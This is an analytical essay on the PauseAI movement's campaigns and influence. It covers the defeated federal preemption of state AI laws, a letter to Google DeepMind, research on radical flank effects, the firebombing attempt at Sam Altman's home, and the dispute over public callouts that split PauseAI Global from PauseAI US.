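In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI through a clause in a large tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. The vote protected the states' power to pass moderate measures, the kind of result pause advocates hope to encourage.

The opposition was much broader than the pause movement. Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties, child safety groups and musicians objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to a five-year compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the clause's main backer, but abandoned it just before the vote. She said she was concerned that technology companies would exploit children, creators and conservatives. After the compromise collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the clause, so the margin makes senators' opposition look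 firmer than it was.

PauseAI US's volunteers contributed at most a small part of that pressure. Opposition to such proposals was still broad a year later, when unions and consumer organisations were among those fighting a new attempt to block state laws (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). Crediting pause campaigners with the 2025 result would require evidence that they swayed Blackburn or another key senator before the compromise failed.

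### The letter to Google DeepMind

In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, accusing the company of breaking its AI safety commitments. Sixty-three politicians signed it. *TIME* magazine covered the letter and established that Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

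PauseAI wrote the letter and recruited the signatories, so its part in this case is clear. The change also matched the letter's complaint. But the institute had its own reasons to want access and dealt with Google separately. Google had publicly promised to cooperate on safety and may already have planned to share the new model. *TIME*'s reporting probably embarrassed the company more than the letter alone could have. PauseAI UK notes the order of events without claiming to have caused the change. Records of when Google decided to share Gemini 3 Pro would help show whether the letter influenced that decision.

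It is reasonable to give PauseAI some credit for the public pressure, and perhaps a little for the access. The signatures were also useful later, when several of the MPs who signed spoke in the December debate. The campaign didn't need a large public following because it relied on politicians' names and a magazine's reach. It also asked a company to keep a promise it had already made, which is far easier than stopping development.

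### Benifei's suggestion

Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led the European Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, spoke at the Brussels conference in February 2026. Da Rui and Fournes write that the event led him to suggest extending the Act's code of practice towards conditional restrictions on development beyond certain levels of capability. The code sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. If adopted, his suggestion could become a limited version of what PauseAI wants.

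PauseAI UK, which ran the event for PauseAI Global, describes his remarks differently. It says Benifei argued that the code could cover internal deployment, a company's use of a model within its own business. That would be a much smaller step, because a rule on internal use could leave a company free to train more powerful models. He may have suggested both. Either way, PauseAI gave him a platform and an audience that welcomed the idea. But he already knew the law well, and his suggestion at a conference doesn't commit anyone to changing it.

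### Small numbers and limited leverage

PauseAI UK's plans depend on it growing much larger. In one scenario, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby every MP. In spring 2026, about 20 volunteers worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 people reliably attended events. In another scenario, an AI catastrophe brings a million people to Westminster and the prime minister opens negotiations for a pause. If the number of marchers doubled every seven months, it would take nearly six years to grow from 1,000 to a million.

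The commenter who questioned the turnout figures put the chance of the second scenario at about 0.5 percent, multiplying a 50 percent chance that growth continues, a 10 percent chance of a large enough catastrophe and a 10 percent chance that the government acts on the protest. Miller replied that the chance of such a catastrophe was nearer 30 percent, and that a government would be much more likely to act after one. If "much more likely" means 50 percent, the result is 7.5 percent. These figures are guesses, and the commenter added that the estimate should also account for how likely so large a protest would be without PauseAI. Miller thought that PauseAI would continue in some form anyway, so donors should instead consider how much bigger the protests would be if PauseAI UK had funding.

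The British government has changed its position only a little so far. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On the day of the Downing Street protest, Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, said ministers should heed warnings from people at the forefront of AI development. By December Burnham was urging world leaders to agree safeguards (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Protesters may have made it easier for him to do so, but Haigh's remark suggests that ministers were listening more to people inside the industry.

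A commenter on the PauseAI Global appeal thought that surveys could already sway legislators and candidates, but that officials in administrations might care less. He also doubted that policymakers always need a constituency before they act, since the White House cut off access to Claude Fable with no visible one demanding it. He thought people with contacts in the White House might have far more influence than a movement. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, but argued that they will not adopt a binding, lasting and international pause without it, because industry and governments both have strong reasons to keep developing AI. He added that one executive can undo another's overnight action just as quickly. The restriction on Fable did not last, which fits his point, but he still has to show that a movement of this size could make a policy last longer.

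Another commenter said he had not donated because PauseAI Global does not operate in the United States or China, where companies build most frontier AI. He guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers started it rather than Australian ones, though he said he had no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers answered that their country has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China, and that smaller countries can propose terms that neither rival would see as surrender. That may help once the two governments want an agreement, but it does little to make American politicians want one. PauseAI Global has since withdrawn its endorsement of the leaders of the American group that shares its name.

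## Whether a radical demand and harsh criticism help or harm moderate efforts

The two organisations fell out over how harshly campaigners should speak about people who work at AI companies. Their quarrel raises the older question of whether a movement's radicals help or hurt its moderates. Sociologists call this influence the radical flank effect. It is positive if moderates gain support because radicals make them look reasonable, and negative if the public blames the whole movement for what its radicals do.

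Elmore's belief in a positive effect comes from animal advocacy. In her 2023 essay, she described how the Good Food Institute, which promotes substitutes for farmed meat, celebrated when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a start-up. At the same time, the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media, and the more radical Direct Action Everywhere was breaking into farms. In Elmore's experience, radical vegans can make it easier for reasonable ones to gain access to institutions. She added in the comments that people think they hate the animal rights group PETA while moving towards its views, and that moderate groups then get the credit. This is difficult to test because public dislike of PETA is also what we would expect if PETA had failed.

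Other animal advocates had different experiences. One commenter who had campaigned for a ban on fur farming often heard from neutral or sympathetic acquaintances that they disliked activists who threw paint on coats and let animals out of cages, though the commenter's organisation had never done either. Radicals can make moderates look good only if the audience can tell the two groups apart, which these acquaintances couldn't do.

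### Experiments and evidence from past protests

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) report two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate faction, whose description stayed the same, and a second faction, whose agenda and tactics varied. When the second faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda did not produce this effect.

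PauseAI has the opposite combination, a radical demand and lawful tactics. If these results carry over to AI, its demand alone will do little to make moderate groups more popular. Elmore could reply that the researchers measured support for a group, whereas she cares about support for a law. She could add that a legislator choosing between licensing and a halt compares the demands directly. That reply is plausible, but the experiments that seem most relevant to her claim still don't support it.

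Evidence from a real campaign has the same limitation. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) uses a survey of about 1,400 British adults, who answered before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, so something else, such as closer attention to climate news, might explain both changes. Just Stop Oil was also radical in its tactics rather than its demand, since it asked only for an end to new oil and gas licences, which is milder for its industry than PauseAI's demand is for AI.

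Radical tactics can help other groups while hurting the one that uses them. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found across six experiments that people were less supportive of movements that used more extreme protest actions. An earlier draft of the paper listed inflammatory rhetoric among such tactics, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. This matters for Elmore because PauseAI US wants to recruit voters itself, so it can't rely only on making other organisations look good.

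The evidence for peaceful protest is more encouraging, and it doesn't depend on a contrast with another group. Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, studied the conservative Tea Party movement's rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. They compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it didn't, since rain keeps people at home but has no obvious connection with their politics. The places without rain later had a stronger local movement, more Republican votes, and representatives who voted more conservatively in Congress. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, found that Democrats gained 1.6 to 2.5 percent of the presidential vote in counties near nonviolent Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans.

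These studies support holding lawful protests, but offer little evidence on whether the protesters should demand a pause or something milder. The Tea Party and the civil rights movement were also far larger than PauseAI. An experiment on AI would be cheap. One commenter on Elmore's essay suggested showing people either a confrontational or a considerate pause protest and measuring how their attitudes changed. To test Elmore's main claim, researchers would also need to vary the demand and then ask participants about licensing.

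### Politicisation

The Tea Party gained influence largely by moving one party, and Elmore feared that AI safety might also become tied to one party. In 2023 she called politicisation the biggest downside of advocacy. She imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to pause AI, after which his opponents would reject the phrase and anyone who favoured regulation would be lumped in with him. She didn't think campaigners could do much to prevent this, and expected AI to become a partisan issue whether they took part or not. Her partial remedy was a broad coalition that would be hard to assign to one side.

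One commenter thought Elmore had dealt too quickly with the risk that protest could turn people who were already moving in the right direction into opponents. At the time, Congress was discussing AI in a sensible, bipartisan way, and European leaders and companies were acknowledging extreme risks. The commenter wondered whether Microsoft executives would have signed a public statement on extinction risk if pause protests had started six months earlier.

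Three years later, a pause seems more likely to become associated with the left than with the right. The politicians who have spoken up for one include Sanders and the Democrats Casar, Ansari and El-Sayed. This may give Republicans a reason to oppose a pause, and perhaps also milder measures from the same politicians. But campaigners have not clearly lost Republicans. Krueger describes support for a pause across the political spectrum, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the ban on state AI laws.

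They have also built some of the coalition Elmore wanted. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. PauseAI lists "no partisan politics" among its values because AI safety is not yet very partisan and, in its view, should stay that way. It also tries to avoid "purity spirals" about using AI, and tells volunteers to take extra care not to look crazy. PauseAI can use these rules to keep its own message neutral, but it can't control which politicians adopt that message. A movement that needs legislators to act will probably have to accept some partisan champions.

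### Cooperation with companies and officials

Many people in AI safety feared that hostile campaigners would make companies and officials less willing to work with moderate groups. Elmore answered in 2023 that newcomers to Washington would learn, as the established advocates had, and that as the subject grew, the public would be less likely to judge everyone by one group. She also thought the access moderates were protecting was worth less than they believed. Outside evaluators needed companies' permission to study their models, but she argued that with enough public pressure, companies might beg for an evaluation.

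The British letter to Google DeepMind gives her some support, since a government institute gained rather than lost early access to a model after public criticism. But the letter accused a company of breaking a particular promise, and attacks on individual employees are more likely to cost the movement allies. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the disendorsement pointed out that a safety researcher inside a company might write a paper that PauseAI could show to politicians. That is less likely to happen if campaigners are also threatening the researcher with prosecution.

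There may already have been a financial cost. Another participant said that large funders and their political allies had become very angry with PauseAI Global, in substantial part because of PauseAI US. If so, PauseAI US hurt an organisation that did not control it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a commenter warned da Rui and Fournes that the public would not distinguish between the two groups just because a note called PauseAI US a distinct entity. The commenter thought that good work by either group would reflect well on the other. Presumably, bad behaviour by one would also harm the other's reputation.

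### Copying the climate movement too early

A contributor to the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* accuses the group of copying the climate movement without understanding why it worked. The contributor argues that climate campaigners could point to a scientific consensus, which AI campaigners lack, so blocking a company's office over extinction risk would persuade no passer-by. The critic compares this to staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century, and adds that many in PauseAI try to compensate by forming coalitions with everyone else who opposes AI.

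The comparison with blockades doesn't apply to PauseAI, whose protests are lawful. Its claim about passers-by is also out of date, since most Americans now worry that AI could threaten human survival. The lack of expert agreement is a better objection. Climate campaigners can tell a minister that the relevant scientists agree on the cause and on roughly what must change, whereas pause campaigners can cite many worried researchers who disagree about how large the danger is and whether a pause is the right response.

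One defender of PauseAI thinks AI is nevertheless the easier subject, because people don't need to understand the technical problem to see why making something smarter than themselves could be dangerous, and most of them would give up nothing in a pause. That may be true of the public, but it isn't true of the companies and governments in the race, which would have to agree to the pause.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

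On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building. Reporters soon linked him to PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform. Goldman reported that, according to PauseAI, he had joined two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote in one of them that "we are close to midnight, it's time to actually act".

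Both PauseAI organisations said he had never been a member. Elmore told Goldman that the server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US used for organising, and that he had taken no further steps to join. He had also asked on the public forum of Stop AI, a group that uses civil disobedience, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said it told him yes and that he then stopped posting. He had therefore been in contact with these groups, but reporters did not find that any of them had directed or encouraged him.

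Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups critically, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against blaming violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause, and thought that ignoring people's concerns could itself feed resentment. Elmore later objected that, by Weiss-Blatt's reasoning, falsely accusing her of inspiring an attack could inspire someone to attack her. She said she had received some frightening comments.

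Weiss-Blatt's argument gives campaigners a reason to be careful about how they describe the danger and to offer people something peaceful to do. It can't settle whether they should describe the danger at all, because a true warning can also frighten someone into violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a related criticism, that experts raised the alarm before they had built a broad coalition to turn anxiety and anger into politics. That criticism partly supports PauseAI, which exists to give worried people letters to write and marches to join.

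PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called such attacks morally wrong and contrary to the group's aims. PauseAI's protest code already required participants to avoid physical and verbal aggression. The LessWrong post *You can't trust violence* urges the wider movement to keep openly advocating nonviolence and to denounce anyone who encourages violence, while admitting that nobody can fully control who joins.

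The research also suggests that these condemnations were good strategy. *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), an earlier study by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, found that violence made protesters seem less reasonable and reduced support for them. In their later experiments, moderates could gain from a faction that used violence, but only if it was a separate group. After the attack, journalists were asking about PauseAI and Stop AI together. Stop AI's two founders had once been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore said she had expelled them for wanting to break the law, but an outsider could easily miss the distinction between the groups. The damage does not seem to have lasted, given how many people signed up with PauseAI UK that September.

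### The dispute over moral criticism

In 2023 Elmore hoped hostility would not be necessary. She wrote that nonviolent hostility might one day have a place, but that campaigners should start with friendly tactics and escalate slowly. By late 2025 she had begun to criticise individuals in public. She called Joe Carlsmith a sellout when the philosopher, who worked at a large charitable funder, explained at length why he was joining Anthropic despite thinking such companies might destroy humanity's future.

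Elmore gave her reasons for callouts in two newsletter posts in June 2026, "On callouts" and "On callouts pt 2", and then in an interview, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, with Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and belongs to PauseAI US. She told him that when she politely asks people at Anthropic whether they have considered the harm, they reply that they have thought about it for ten years and give a practised justification. She argued that an insult might make them examine their motives, and that it also warns the audience not to trust someone only because they sound thoughtful. She thinks it is a mistake to keep giving people the benefit of the doubt when waiting to be proved right could get everyone killed. A critic on LessWrong noted that she had also credited callouts with bringing in donations and recruits.

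At least one person responded as Elmore hoped. In *The moral critic of the AI industry*, her interviewer says he had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, but her reaction made him ask whether he had been too forgiving. He already followed AI safety closely, though, and interviewed her because he found her perspective clarifying. His response also doesn't show whether callouts persuade the people they target. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the kind of departure she wants, but crediting it to her would require Coxon's own testimony.

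Shapira valued Elmore's challenge to people's decisions, which he said made it easier for him to criticise the industry too. He was less comfortable when she guessed at their insecurities, because some guesses would be wrong and would distract from the moral point. Elmore replied that motives affect what people do and that listeners can judge for themselves. She also conceded that she says many things more angrily than necessary and that her posts are not all calculated for their effect, which makes it harder to defend every callout as strategy.

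Elmore alienated some people who were already on her side. After she said in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* that she was writing off effective altruists close to the industry, a reader replied that he had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts. He agreed that people should stop working on AI development, but objected to being grouped with those who were doing that work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing introduced many people to AI risk and who also wants an international treaty, disliked how she called out company employees. By her account, he told her, "I'm afraid what you will do if you have power in my movement."

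Elmore has also raised the possibility of criminal trials for AI developers, comparing them with the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg for crimes that no law had defined when they committed them. She told Shapira that she opposed vigilante justice and was not advocating executions, but that it would be just to imprison people who knowingly put everyone at such risk. She wanted employees to imagine that outcome and leave now. Some LessWrong users took this as a threat of state violence, while others answered that societies use trials instead of violence. A more practical objection is that people who expect prison after a pause have a strong reason to prevent one. Elmore suggested that those who cooperate might avoid jail, which would reduce their incentive to resist a pause if they believed it.

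PauseAI Global rejected this approach when it disendorsed PauseAI US's leadership around the start of September 2026, though it said it looked forward to working with supporters in the United States. It said, "We endorse pointing out harmful actions. But we condemn attacks on people's character." It argued that such attacks conflict with its commitment to nonviolence and that a movement can't win by vilifying people it is trying to bring to the table. It also believed the AI safety community was starting to change its mind about a pause, and wanted to make that easy.

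Elmore had already answered this in June. In her view, hesitating to correct the people building dangerous AI sacrifices the world for their comfort, and everyone she had called out had knowingly sided with a company.

PauseAI Global drew criticism even from people who disliked Elmore's conduct. Several said that actions are evidence of character and the public needs to judge whether the people running AI companies can be trusted. One called it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence. Another asked why a movement for a treaty between governments needed to involve the companies at all. Yudkowsky did not endorse all of PauseAI Global's reasoning, but said that in its position he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change his organisation's name.

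A workable compromise suggested in the thread is for an organisation to publish what a company promised and what it did, and leave judgments about character to individuals. Members could then check the claims themselves instead of repeating guesses about people's motives. Critics would lose little, since a record of broken promises is damaging enough. Elmore would probably find this too mild, because it gives up the personal shame that she thinks makes people leave.

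Another participant thought there might be room for both styles, as a "good cop, bad cop" routine, and suggested that Elmore give up the PauseAI name and start a group with a more combative name. This suggestion fits the research on radical flanks better than the present arrangement does. If harsh criticism makes other groups look moderate, they will be groups the public can tell apart from the critics, which is difficult when two organisations are called PauseAI.
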